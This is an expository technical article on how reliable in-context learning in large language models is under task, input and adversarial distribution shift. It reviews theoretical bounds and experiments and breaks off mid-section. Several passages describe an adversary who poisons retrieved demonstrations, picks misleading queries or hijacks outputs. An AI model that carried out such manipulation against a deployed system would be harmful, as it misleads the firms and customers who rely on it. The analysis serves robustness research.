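# Adversarial distribution shift and the reliability of in-context learning in large language models

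## In-context learning and the ways a task can shift

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. This first phase of training, called pretraining, sets the weights. The older way to teach the model a new task is to train it further, which changes the weights again. With in-context learning, the user instead writes a few worked examples into the prompt, adds a new case, and lets the model continue the text.

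Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example added and 71.2% with the larger number of examples.

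A firm that wants its customer messages sorted might use a prompt like this:

```
You charged my card twice → billing
The parcel never came → delivery
Please send me an invoice → billing
The courier left the box in the rain → delivery
Why is there a fee on my account? →
```

Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, a worked input-output pair. The last line is the query, a new input for which the model must produce an output, and the correct output is "billing". No line states the rule, and the demonstrations don't fully determine it. If the query were "The courier charged me a fee", a rule about money would give one label and a rule about couriers would give the other. Whatever leads the model to choose one over the other has to come from pretraining.

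It is unclear how much of this is learning. The model's training text may have included thousands of sorting exercises, and the model may need the demonstrations only to identify which one it has been given. Brown and colleagues chose terms that cover both learning a new task and recognising a familiar one. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use "in-context learning" for cases where the model appears to learn something new. The distinction matters for reliability because a model that only recognises familiar tasks may do poorly on new ones.

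### Tasks and expected error

A task is a rule that links inputs to outputs, possibly with some randomness in the outputs. Sorting messages by department is one task, and sorting the same messages by urgency is another. The pretraining task distribution gives the probabilities with which different tasks occur in the training data. Its support is the set of tasks with positive probability (or positive density, where tasks vary continuously). For a commercial language model, this distribution is implicit in the training text and nobody has written it down, so an outsider can mostly only guess whether a given task lies in the support.

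Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, made the notion of success precise. Take a task f at random from a task distribution P. Take N inputs and a query at random too, apply f to the inputs to make the demonstrations, and compare the output of the model M with the true answer f(x_query). The expected error is the average of that comparison over all the random choices:

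L_P(M) = E[ ℓ( M(x₁, f(x₁), …, x_N, f(x_N), x_query), f(x_query) ) ]

Here E stands for the average and ℓ for the loss, usually the squared difference between the two numbers.

Because this is an average, it can be low even if the model does badly on rare tasks. Suppose a model is off by 1 on a task that makes up one prompt in ten thousand, and answers everything else perfectly. Its expected error is 0.0001. Garg and colleagues accordingly say that a model learns "most" functions in a class. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, similarly require the average error to fall to a stated level once the prompt is long enough. Neither definition limits the error on that rare task, which someone able to choose the task could pick deliberately.

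### What can change, and who changes it

Task shift is a change between pretraining and use in the rule itself or in how common each rule is. For example, the firm might start to sort by urgency, or swap its two labels so that "billing" now marks the delivery complaints. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) writes task shift as P ≠ Q, where P is the distribution of tasks in pretraining and Q is the distribution in use, and notes that theoretical analyses often assume the two are equal.

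In input shift, the rule stays the same but the inputs change, as when the messages start to arrive in Portuguese. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) isolates this shift by holding the distributions of tasks and noise fixed, so that only the inputs can explain a difference in error. Sometimes only the query changes, as when the demonstrations are four short complaints and the query is a three-page letter from a solicitor.

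Label noise makes each demonstration less informative without changing the rule or the inputs. This would happen if the clerk who labelled the old messages got one in ten wrong.

The wording of the instruction, which many prompts place above the demonstrations, can also change. A model may respond differently to "Sort each message by topic" and "Which department should answer this?", even though both describe the same task here. Brown and colleagues found that a task description improved GPT-3's performance at removing stray symbols from words, but comparing an instruction with none does not measure the effect of rewording it.

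Finally, someone can alter a single demonstration, for example by changing the label on the missing-parcel example to "billing" and leaving the other three lines unchanged. The change looks just like a clerk's mistake, but someone who chooses the line and its replacement can steer the model's answer in a way that random mistakes seldom do.

Most such changes are accidents, caused by a new product line, a careless clerk, or a customer who writes in another language. In an adversarial shift, somebody chooses the change, within stated limits, to make the model's error as large as possible. The resulting prompt may be word for word one that an accident could have produced, but it can turn up far more often. A bad prompt that arises by chance once in a million does the firm almost no harm, whereas an adversary who has found it can send it every time.

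Who could do this depends on how the firm has built its system. Any customer controls the last line of the prompt, because customers write the queries. Many systems also retrieve their demonstrations by searching a store of past cases and pasting the closest ones into the prompt, so anyone who can add a case to the store can influence the demonstrations. A client who supplies their own labels and examples chooses the task itself.

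The "stated limits" in the definition matter because an adversary who rewrites all four demonstrations to fit another rule has set a different task, with a different right answer, without fooling the model. So a claim that a model withstands adversarial shift means little unless we know which lines the adversary may change and by how much.

These shifts are different from attacks that break a model's safety rules. A model that sends a delivery complaint to the billing department has made a mistake without doing anything forbidden. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes jailbreaking from hijacking. A jailbreak aims to get past the safety filters, and any unsafe response counts as a success. Hijacking means altering demonstrations so that the model gives an output the attacker has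 chosen, which may be innocuous. The two overlap when the chosen output is unsafe. Unlike a hijacker, an adversary who only wants a large error will accept any answer that is wrong enough. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still be easy to mislead about which label goes on which message, so a good record on jailbreaks is weak evidence of reliable in-context learning.

### The regression testbed

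With real text, it is hard to determine the best possible answer to a prompt, and harder to determine what the model was trained on. Much of the research therefore uses numbers instead of words. Garg and colleagues introduced the setting that most later theory uses, in which every task is a linear rule.

Each task is a list of d numbers, the weight vector β. Every coordinate of β comes from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance ψ². Each input x is also a list of d numbers, from a Gaussian with variance 1 in the standard version. The label is

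y = x·β + ε

where x·β means "multiply each coordinate of x by the matching coordinate of β and add up the results", and ε is noise with variance σ². The prompt holds N demonstrations (x_i, y_i) and then x_query. Every prompt has a fresh β, which the model never sees and has to work out from the demonstrations. Without noise, d demonstrations are enough to fix β exactly, because they amount to d equations in d unknowns. Fewer leave it partly open.

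Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) from scratch on noiseless prompts with d = 20. Its error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Memorization can't explain these results, because picking the best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training for each new prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2.

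The testbed is useful because researchers know both the right answer and the best answer anyone could give from the demonstrations alone. They can also change one factor at a time. Changing how β is generated produces task shift, changing how x is generated produces input shift, σ sets the noise, and an attacker can overwrite any single pair. Separating these changes is useful because their effects can differ greatly. Garg and colleagues tripled the weights and, separately, tripled the inputs. Either change triples the true labels, yet with 40 demonstrations the error was 0.028 for the tripled weights and 0.58 for the tripled inputs.

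The testbed also shows that a task can be in the support of the training distribution and still be too rare to appear in training. A Gaussian gives positive density to every β, so every linear rule is in the support (a quadratic rule is not). With d = 20 and ψ = 1, a typical β has length about 4.5. A β ten times as long is still in the support, but in practice it will never occur in training.

The testbed leaves out most of language. It has no instruction, so it cannot represent a reworded one. Its labels carry no meaning, whereas "billing" means something to a language model before the first demonstration. It contains one family of rules, while a language model is trained on an unknown mixture of very many kinds. Garg and colleagues show that transformers can encode real learning procedures, but they leave open how far large language models do so.

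### Two predictors

Two formulas for turning demonstrations into a prediction recur throughout the theory. The first is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It picks the weights β̂ that make

Σ (y_i − x_i·β)² + λ|β|²

as small as possible, where |β|² is the sum of the squared coordinates, and then predicts ŷ = x_query·β̂. If X is the table with the inputs as its rows, y the column of labels and I the identity matrix, the solution is

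β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, state the standard result that ridge regression with penalty λ = σ²/ψ² gives the lowest average error any predictor can reach in this testbed. The penalty rises with the label noise σ² because noisier labels are less reliable, and a higher penalty pulls the estimate closer to zero. The penalty falls as the weights vary more widely (larger ψ²), because large weights are then more likely. With no noise, the penalty is zero and ridge regression becomes ordinary least squares.

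The other formula is the one-step predictor, and it is much cruder. Start from the guess β = 0 and measure the misfit to the demonstrations by ½ Σ (x_i·β − y_i)². Gradient descent improves a guess by moving it in the direction in which the misfit falls fastest, which at zero is the direction Σ y_i x_i. Take one step of size γ/N that way, stop, and use the result to predict:

ŷ = γ x_query · (1/N) Σ y_i x_i

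The prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels in the prompt, where each label y_i is weighted in proportion to x_i·x_query, a measure of how well its input lines up with the query. Transformers use attention to weigh parts of their input against each other, and a simplified "linear" form of attention, which omits the usual normalisation of the weights, can compute this sum exactly. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that when the inputs are standard Gaussian, the one-layer linear-attention network with the lowest pretraining loss is the one-step predictor.

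The constant γ gets its value in training and keeps it whatever the prompt contains. For standard Gaussian inputs the formula of Wu and colleagues reduces to

γ = N / (N + d + 1 + σ²/ψ²)

where N is the number of demonstrations per prompt in pretraining. With d = 20, N = 40 and no noise this is 40/61, or about 0.66. Ridge regression, by contrast, works out its correction XᵀX afresh from the inputs actually in the prompt.

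In that noiseless case, ridge regression recovers β exactly and makes no error. The one-layer network's minimum error, by Wu and colleagues' expression, is 21/61, or about 0.34 on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. But when the noise is at least comparable in size to the signal and prompts in use are about as long as those in pretraining, Wu and colleagues prove that the one-step predictor's error beyond the unavoidable noise matches ridge regression's up to a constant factor. They also explicitly state that the two are different estimators.

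Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, equate the trained one-layer network with ridge regression and base a guarantee against adversarial shift on that equivalence. Mahankali and colleagues explain why the equivalence can't hold exactly. The network's effective weights are at most a quadratic function of the inputs in the demonstrations, while ridge regression needs the inverse of a matrix made from those inputs, which is a far more complicated function. Adding attention heads (parallel copies of the same operation) only adds more terms of the same low degree. Applying a robustness result for ridge regression to the one-layer network therefore requires a separate argument.

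## The assumption that new tasks resemble pretraining tasks

Most guarantees for in-context learning assume something about where the task in the prompt comes from. The strictest assumption is that the task comes from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks. Looser versions allow rare tasks to become common, or the tasks themselves to change a little. The exact assumption matters because an adversary will look for whatever it excludes.

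### The prompt as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a language model uses the evidence in its prompt to infer which task it faces. In this account, every pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that governs which words tend to follow which. A biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict a document well, a model has to infer its concept from the opening words. If a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, the model infers the biography concept in the same way and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

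A concept plays the role of a task here. Each task t has a prior probability p(t), which reflects how common it was in pretraining. Bayes' rule combines this with the prompt to give a posterior probability:

p(t | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | t) · p(t)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The prediction is then an average over tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

p(output | prompt) = Σ_t p(output | prompt, t) · p(t | prompt)

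If the posterior probability after the firm's demonstrations is 70% for sorting by department and 30% for sorting by urgency, the prediction weights the two rules in that proportion.

When only two tasks are possible, the log odds of the right task start at the log of its prior odds, and each demonstration adds ln[p(demonstration | right task) / p(demonstration | rival)]. This evidence is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

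Suppose the right task has prior odds of one in a million, a deficit of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. If each demonstration supplies 0.5 nats of evidence for it on average, the task passes even odds after 28 demonstrations. At 0.05 nats each, it takes 277. A posterior of 99% needs another 4.6 nats, which brings the totals to 37 and 369. The prediction mostly follows the wrong task until the deficit is nearly gone. After 20 demonstrations at 0.5 nats each, for example, the right task still has a posterior of only about 2%. If its prior is zero, the posterior stays at zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

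Suppose the firm's clerk mislabels one message in ten. A label helps identify which rule is in force only when the two rules disagree on the message, and it then provides an average of 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. So 0.5 nats per demonstration means the rules disagree on about 28% of messages, and 0.05 nats means they disagree on about 3%.

### What an adversary gains from this

The number of demonstrations needed is roughly the initial deficit divided by the evidence per demonstration. An adversary can therefore raise it by choosing a task that is rare, hard to tell from a common task, or both. Rarity has less effect, because the deficit grows only with the logarithm of how rare the task is. Making a task a thousand times rarer adds 6.9 nats, which takes about 14 more demonstrations to overcome at 0.5 nats each. Cutting the evidence per demonstration to a tenth multiplies the number needed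 by ten.

Two rules that agree on 97% of messages mostly give the same answer, so confusing them does little harm on average. Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for queries that come from the same source as the demonstrations. When the demonstrations can't separate the right concept from its rivals, the average extra error still shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each example, under some smoothness conditions. This result doesn't cover an adversary who writes the query, because they can pick it from the 3% on which the rules disagree.

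An adversary who also picks the demonstrations can take all of them from the other 97%, so that they supply no evidence and the prompt doesn't determine the answer. Even a careful human reader could only guess. I would count that as an unfair question rather than a failure of the model, so a useful test must use only prompts from which somebody could work out the answer.

The main theorem of Xie and colleagues covers the case where the evidence separates the tasks. Prompts join examples in ways that ordinary documents seldom do. In a biography, for instance, "German" is seldom followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump between examples in a prompt can produce misleading evidence. The theorem requires each example to provide enough information to distinguish the correct concept from every rival despite this distortion. When this condition holds, the most likely output becomes the correct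 one as the number of examples grows without limit, however rare the concept was in pretraining.

The theorem also requires that the model reproduce the pretraining distribution exactly, that the prompt's concept belong to the pretraining family with a positive prior, and that the separator between examples not strongly favour one concept. Xie and colleagues note that an adversarial separator could look like part of the input, but they assume this doesn't happen. Their result is therefore reassuring about an adversary who picks a rare but supported task and supplies unlimited honest demonstrations, but not about one who keeps the prompt short, chooses a task outside the pretraining family or tampers with the text.

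"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tests its account on small networks pretrained on 1,000 documents in an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed on prompts built from five random concepts outside the pretraining family, as expected if the networks gave those concepts zero prior probability. Five concepts is very few, so this is weak evidence about models pretrained on thousands of kinds of text.

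Two other results from the same experiments fit the theory less well. In one setting, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same pretraining loss but in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%, respectively. A low average loss on documents evidently doesn't determine how well a network handles prompts, which are rare in pretraining. Reordering the same four demonstrations also changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. If the demonstrations are independent given the task, their order carries no information, and an ideal predictor would ignore it.

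Whether large language models are Bayesian in this sense is disputed. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert judgement, describes evidence that these models violate the martingale property. This property requires that a forecast stay the same, on average over the possible next examples, when one more example arrives. A Bayesian learner satisfies it whenever the order of the data doesn't matter. The Bayesian account is probably best read as describing an ideal predictor, which real models approximate to an unknown degree.

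Even in the ideal case, rare tasks can still be learned. In the noiseless regression testbed, a single label that contradicts a rival rule eliminates it, so the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on how unusual the correct rule is. Trained networks can fail on unusual rules even when the context determines the answer, so too little evidence can't explain those failures.

### Unfamiliar instructions and unfamiliar tasks

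The zero-prior case combines two situations that *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) separates: an unfamiliar task and an unfamiliar way of asking for a familiar one. The paper calls an instruction "supported" for a task if pretraining paired the two with positive probability. In Indian English, "please revert with the numbers" means "please reply with the numbers", whereas "revert" in code usually means "undo". A model may have learned the word and how to draft replies without ever seeing the word used to request a reply. Plain Bayesian updating then gives the right task a posterior of zero because of that one word.

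Where the instruction appears matters as well. Tong and colleagues distinguish seven prompt formats:

| Instruction | Placement | Example | Effect of more demonstrations, in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Once | "Classify ticket priority" | Error falls exponentially, down to the model's own approximation error |
| Unsupported | Once | "revert" for "reply" | The same for an idealised predictor, if the instruction's cost is finite |
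| Supported | Repeated | "task: sentiment" in every record | As for a single supported instruction; the copies add no evidence |
| Unsupported | Repeated | "operation: Atlas" in every record | As for a single unsupported instruction |
| Supported | Varying | "sentiment" in one record, "tone" in another | Error falls exponentially, and the paraphrases can add evidence |
| Unsupported | Varying | "triage_acme", then "route_7G" | Convergence only if evidence outgrows the accumulated cost |
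| Mixed | Some records corrupted | "sentimnet" among correct labels | Convergence only if evidence outgrows the cost of the errors |

For supported instructions, the difference between the model's output probability and that of the right task is at most

c·e^(−αN) + ε

once the number of demonstrations N is large enough. The rate α depends on the rival task that is hardest to tell from the right one. The constant c absorbs the prior and other effects that don't grow with N. The last term, ε, is the gap between the actual model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and adding demonstrations need not reduce it. The theorem assumes a finite set of tasks, independent demonstrations from the right task, and some average evidence separating every pair of tasks.

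The odds against the right task can't be calculated for an unsupported instruction, because they involve division by zero. Tong and colleagues avoid this by moving in a straight line from a supported instruction to the unsupported one in embedding space, the space of numerical codes that the model uses for words. They extend the log odds along this line and assume that the values remain finite. Under this assumption, the unsupported instruction adds a fixed number of nats to the log odds against the right task.

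In the worked example, an instruction that added 10 nats to the deficit would raise it from 13.8 to 23.8, and 48 demonstrations at 0.5 nats each would overcome it. Repeating the same instruction in every record wouldn't increase the deficit further, because the copies come from a single choice. If every record instead had its own strange label that added 0.3 nats, each demonstration would reduce the deficit by only 0.2 nats overall, and the right task would need 70 demonstrations to overcome the original 13.8. At 0.6 nats per label, each demonstration would increase the deficit by 0.1 nats.

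Much depends on the assumption that the cost is finite. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining distribution doesn't determine the cost of an instruction it never paired with the task, so the value comes from the chosen extension. Their result for the actual model also requires the model to stay close to the extended predictor. If these conditions hold and the demonstrations are informative, a fixed odd phrasing need not make in-context learning fail. But an adversary who searches for the most misleading phrasing may find one with a very large cost, and the unconditional guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who can vary the phrasing from record to record.

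Their experiments support parts of this picture. In one, the model had to name a sport associated with a country. Some prompts used distinctive national sports, which pin down the rule, while others used sports that fit several rules. With eight demonstrations, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Ambiguous demonstrations | Identifying demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.4% | 55.9% |
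| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 20.2% | 60.2% |

The larger model was only about four percentage points more accurate in either condition, whereas the choice of demonstrations changed accuracy by about 40 points. So an adversary might do considerable damage by selecting examples, without falsifying any. But some of the lost accuracy must come from prompts that don't determine the answer, and the comparison doesn't separate that from the model's mistakes.

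Tong and colleagues also gave Qwen3-235B-A22B three-digit addition problems with between 1 and 50 demonstrations. With the usual plus sign, the log probability of each correct digit hardly changed as they added demonstrations. With a multiplication sign used consistently to mean addition, it changed sharply at first and then settled. When the sign varied at random among multiplication, division and subtraction, the log probability still made large jumps even with many demonstrations. This matches the predicted contrast between fixed and varying instructions, but the test covers one query with one answer (1345) and measures sensitivity rather than accuracy. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that no one can verify that the mismatched signs were unsupported in pretraining.

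### Breaking an unfamiliar task into familiar steps

If the task itself has a prior of zero, no phrasing or number of demonstrations will make the ideal predictor select it. Tong and colleagues point out that a model may still be able to carry it out in pieces. Suppose a plan turns the task into K steps, each a supported task, and the demonstrations show the intermediate results. The model then faces a familiar task at every step, and the total error is at most the sum of the step errors:

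Σ_k (c_k·e^(−α_k N) + ε_k)

Ten steps with an error of 1% each give a bound of 10% on the overall error. If one of the ten has an error of 30% instead, the bound rises to 39%, so a single weak step can make an otherwise reliable plan unreliable.

One experiment compared plans for seven-digit addition on Llama3.2-3B, a small model that could already reliably add numbers of up to five digits. The researchers first trained it on 20,000 six-digit additions. One plan used only six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by ten and a final combining step, with 10,000 further training examples for each required operation. Another plan included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, which the model couldn't do reliably, and it performed worse than asking for the answer directly. Because the familiar steps were familiar through extra training, the experiment is better evidence about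 the quality of plans than about learning from demonstrations.

The theorem assumes a plan is given and doesn't explain how a model would find one. It also requires the error bound at each step to hold for every intermediate result that can occur. An adversary can set a task for which nobody has a suitable plan, or choose inputs that lead to the weakest step. Xie and colleagues had suggested a related way around the zero prior, which is that a model might handle an unseen pairing of content and syntax if it had learned general operations such as copying or reordering.

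### When only the frequencies change

A different kind of guarantee concerns the average error over a stream of tasks whose frequencies have changed. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, measure the change by the chi-squared divergence. For a pretraining distribution P and a new distribution Q, it is

χ²(Q, P) = E_P[ (Q(t)/P(t) − 1)² ]

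where the average runs over pretraining tasks. If Q doubles the frequency of half the tasks and drops the rest, the ratio is 2 or 0, and χ² is 1. If Q includes any task that P rules out, χ² is infinite. All the distributions within a given divergence of P form a "ball" around it. The largest expected error over such a set is the worst-case risk, for which Zhang, Zhang and Liu derive a bound involving the model's capacity.

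Ma and colleagues study regression tasks of differing difficulty. A smooth function is easy to estimate from a few points and a jagged one is hard, and pretraining mixes several levels of smoothness. They bound the trained network's squared error on the new tasks, beyond unavoidable noise, by

4R·√((χ² + 1)·G) + 2B

R is a limit on the size of the true answers, and G is the network's average excess error over the ideal Bayesian predictor in pretraining. B is the ideal predictor's squared error on the new tasks. The change in frequencies multiplies only G. With R = 1 and G = 0.0001, the part of the bound containing G is 0.04 without a shift and 0.4 at χ² = 99. To bring it back to 0.04, G would have to fall a hundredfold.

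They then show that a large enough transformer with enough pretraining data can make G as small as required, and that the ideal predictor does well on every supported task. For functions of smoothness s with d inputs, the error after N demonstrations is at most

C·N^(−2s/(2s + d))

and this holds at once for every new task distribution in a chi-squared ball around the tasks of that smoothness. With s = 2 and d = 5, ten times as many demonstrations cut the bound by a factor of 2.8. If the function really depends on a single combination of the five inputs, a companion theorem improves the factor to 6.3. Ma and colleagues also prove that even a predictor designed with full knowledge of the new distribution couldn't improve at a faster rate, so long as no task becomes more than a fixed number of times as common.

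In the theorem, the size of the ball is set first, and the network and pretraining set are then made large enough for it. For a firm with a finished model, the order is reversed, because its adversary can choose the shift after seeing the model. Ma and colleagues accordingly list large shifts, small networks, limited pretraining data and changes of support as cases where further training may help. The ball also surrounds a single difficulty level rather than the whole pretraining mixture. If that level makes up only 1% of pretraining, χ² + 1 can be up to a hundred times larger when measured against the mixture, and the network has to be correspondingly more accurate.

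In simulations with 30 demonstrations and four smoothness levels, a 24-layer transformer had similar errors with and without a shift. The errors in each comparison were averages over 100,000 random test functions. This is good evidence about the shift tested, but the simulations did not include a search for the shift that would hurt the transformer most.

### How much a chi-squared ball allows

A short calculation shows what an adversary can achieve inside the ball. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of prompts in pretraining and a fraction q after the shift. Write w for the ratio Q/P, which has an average of 1 under P, and let F be 1 when the model fails and 0 otherwise. Then

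q − p = E_P[ (w − 1)(F − p) ]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average can't exceed the square root of E_P[(w − 1)²] times the square root of E_P[(F − p)²]. Those two averages are χ² and p(1 − p), so

q ≤ p + √(χ²·p(1 − p))

With p = 1% and χ² = 1, the failure rate can reach about 11%. An adversary gets there by making the failing prompts about eleven times as common and everything else about a tenth rarer. Larger shifts and rarer failures give these limits:

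| Failure rate in pretraining | Limit at χ² = 1 | Limit at χ² = 10 | Limit at χ² = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 32% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 0.10% | 0.32% | 1.0% |

The reassurance in the bottom row does not extend to a customer who has found a bad prompt and sends it every time. If the underlying task had a probability of one in a million, making it the only task gives χ² = 999,999. Where tasks vary continuously, any single task has probability zero, and χ² is infinite. A guarantee over a ball of moderate size therefore covers an adversary who shifts the mix of tasks, but not the more obvious one who repeats a single attack.

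The assumption also excludes any input shift in the setting of Ma and colleagues. All their pretraining tasks share one input distribution, so a task with a different input distribution lies outside the support, even if its rule appeared in pretraining.

### When the tasks themselves move

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* avoids the problem of support by measuring how far tasks move. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Each task is itself a distribution of input-output pairs, which gives a distance between tasks. Applying the same idea again, with whole tasks in place of pairs, gives a distance W(P, Q) between task distributions. For a fixed predictor, the expected errors under P and Q then differ by at most

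L_loss·(L_f + √2·max(1, L_f))·W(P, Q)

L_loss limits how fast the loss can change as the prediction or the true label changes, and L_f limits how fast the prediction can change as the demonstrations or the query change. The proof pairs each pretraining task with its replacement, uses these constants to bound how much the changed label, query and demonstrations can each affect the loss, and adds up the bounds.

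The bound is linear, so halving the distance halves the maximum change in expected error. With L_loss = L_f = 1, the multiplier is about 2.4, so a shift of 0.01 changes the expected error by at most 0.024. If L_f is 10, the maximum is 0.24.

The two measures can disagree completely about which shifts are large. Take rules of the form y = βx in the first row below, with inputs between −1 and 1:

| Shift | Chi-squared divergence | Wasserstein distance |
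|---|---|---|
| The only rule changes from y = x to y = 1.01x | Infinite | At most 0.01 |
| A one-in-a-million task becomes the only task | 999,999 | The average distance from the pretraining tasks to that task |
| Failing tasks rise from 1% to 11% of prompts | About 1 | About 0.1 times the average distance moved |

A Wasserstein set thus includes tasks that were absent from pretraining, provided they are close to ones that were present. It can also include an attacker who repeats a single task, but only if its radius is at least the average distance from that task to all the pretraining tasks. A model pretrained on very diverse tasks may therefore get only a weak guarantee for any single task, even one it has seen.

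A second theorem in the *Unified Framework* also accounts for the error from learning from finite data, but its bound is very loose. The bound contains a term that shrinks as k^(−1/(d_x + d_y)), where k is the number of demonstrations and d_x and d_y are the dimensions of the input and output. With 20 input dimensions and one output dimension, halving this term takes about two million times as many demonstrations. Yet Garg and colleagues' transformer was nearly exact after only 40 demonstrations in the noiseless testbed. The theorem is useful for showing how a shift adds to the error, but not for predicting the error of a particular network.

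Both theorems assume that inputs and outputs stay within fixed limits and that the demonstrations are sampled from the task without tampering. The analysis also ignores the order of the demonstrations, so it does not cover an adversary who reorders them. However, its smoothness assumption implies that moving one of k demonstrations by a distance D can change the prediction by at most L_f·D/k. With L_f = 10 and D = 1, that bound is 0.25 with 40 demonstrations and 2.5 with four.

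Whether the bound is useful then depends on the size of L_f. The *Unified Framework* proves that L_f is finite for a transformer with fixed weights and bounded inputs by multiplying constants for each layer. If each of 12 layers could double a difference, the product would be 4,096, and a shift of 0.01 would give a bound far too large to be useful. A network might be much less sensitive in practice, but showing this requires studying the trained network.

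## Why trained transformers fail outside their training range

The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained came very close to least squares on new linear rules, but this doesn't show that it had learned least squares. Similarly, one program might convert Fahrenheit to Celsius with the formula, while another looks up the answer in a table covering 0 to 100 degrees. Both give the same answer for every temperature in the table, so testing within that range can't show which method a program uses.

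Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) point out in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* that even a perfectly trained network is only guaranteed to match ridge regression on the support of the training prompts. Outside it, the prediction depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the loss function. To find out what a network has learned, researchers need to test it on prompts that are unlike the training prompts but that least squares can still solve.

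### Which shifts linear attention tolerates

Garg and colleagues reported early signs of tolerance, both when the prompts differed from those in training and when the query differed from the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues explained much of this for a network with one layer of linear attention. They proved that training from a suitable starting point leads to the prediction

ŷ = x_query · Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ y_i x_i

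where M is the number of demonstrations in the new prompt. The matrix Γ stays fixed after training. When the training prompts are long, it is close to the covariance of the training inputs, which records how widely the coordinates vary and how they vary together. With standard Gaussian inputs, the formula is the one-step predictor, and Γ⁻¹ amounts to the constant γ.

The network tolerates task shift because the labels enter the formula only once. If the weights β triple, the labels, the prediction and the correct answer all triple. If the labels contain noise or come from a nonlinear rule, the prediction approaches the best linear approximation as the prompts in training and in use get longer. The network also tolerates queries from almost anywhere, provided there are many demonstrations. With few, a query at right angles to every demonstration gets a prediction of zero.

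Tripling the inputs increases the error much more. Both factors in each product y_i x_i triple, so the estimate of β grows ninefold when it should stay the same. The prediction is then nine times the correct value, and its squared error is 64 times that of always predicting zero. Least squares avoids this because it recomputes XᵀX from the inputs in the prompt.

The one-layer network still fails when it is trained on more varied inputs. Zhang and colleagues considered training prompts in which each coordinate's variance is drawn anew for each prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For very long prompts, the trained network's average prediction is a third of the right answer, because a fixed Γ can't undo a covariance that changes from prompt to prompt.

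Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on regression with 20-dimensional inputs. Larger networks did better, up to a point. Networks trained on only one input covariance handled varied inputs of ordinary size but failed when the variances were four or nine times as large. Training on varied inputs helped, although these networks still did worse than least squares at the largest scale. Error also jumped when prompts were longer than those in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was due to the positional encodings for positions not seen in training.

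Ahuja and Lopez-Paz shifted the mean of the inputs instead of changing their scale. The training inputs had ten coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the test inputs had every mean shifted to 2 or 4. They compared GPT-2-style transformers with a simpler network that averages an encoding of the demonstrations. The transformers degraded more gracefully when the means were 2, but neither kind of network learned from its prompt when they were 4. How the networks ranked on familiar prompts didn't predict how they ranked on shifted ones, so a firm that chose a model by ordinary test scores could easily pick the more fragile one.

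A zero prior can't explain these failures. The shifted inputs were in the support but too rare to turn up in training.

### A test with an exact answer

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (posted in 2025, revised in 2026), Naim, Bolte and Asher changed the rule but not the inputs. Under the one-layer theory, this kind of shift should be harmless. Their tasks are noiseless polynomials of degree 1 to 6 in one variable. A degree-1 prompt might contain the pairs (−0.5, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.7), followed by the query 1. The only line through both points is 0.5 + 0.8x, so the answer is 1.3.

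In training, they drew both inputs and coefficients uniformly from [−1, 1]. For each degree they trained a separate 12-layer transformer from scratch for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, with up to 41 points in a prompt. At test time the inputs still came from [−1, 1], but the coefficients came from [−σ, σ]. (Here σ is the width of the range and has nothing to do with label noise.)

Setting σ = 10 has the same effect as multiplying every label by ten, like converting centimetres to millimetres. The example becomes (−0.5, 1) and (0.25, 7), with the answer 13.

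Naim and colleagues define two kinds of in-context learning. *In-distribution* learning requires the model to predict within ε of the right answer when the polynomial, demonstrations and query all come from the training distributions, and the prompt has at least n + 1 demonstrations, enough to determine a polynomial of degree n. *Distribution-independent* learning requires the same accuracy for every polynomial of that degree, every query and every set of demonstrations that determines the polynomial.

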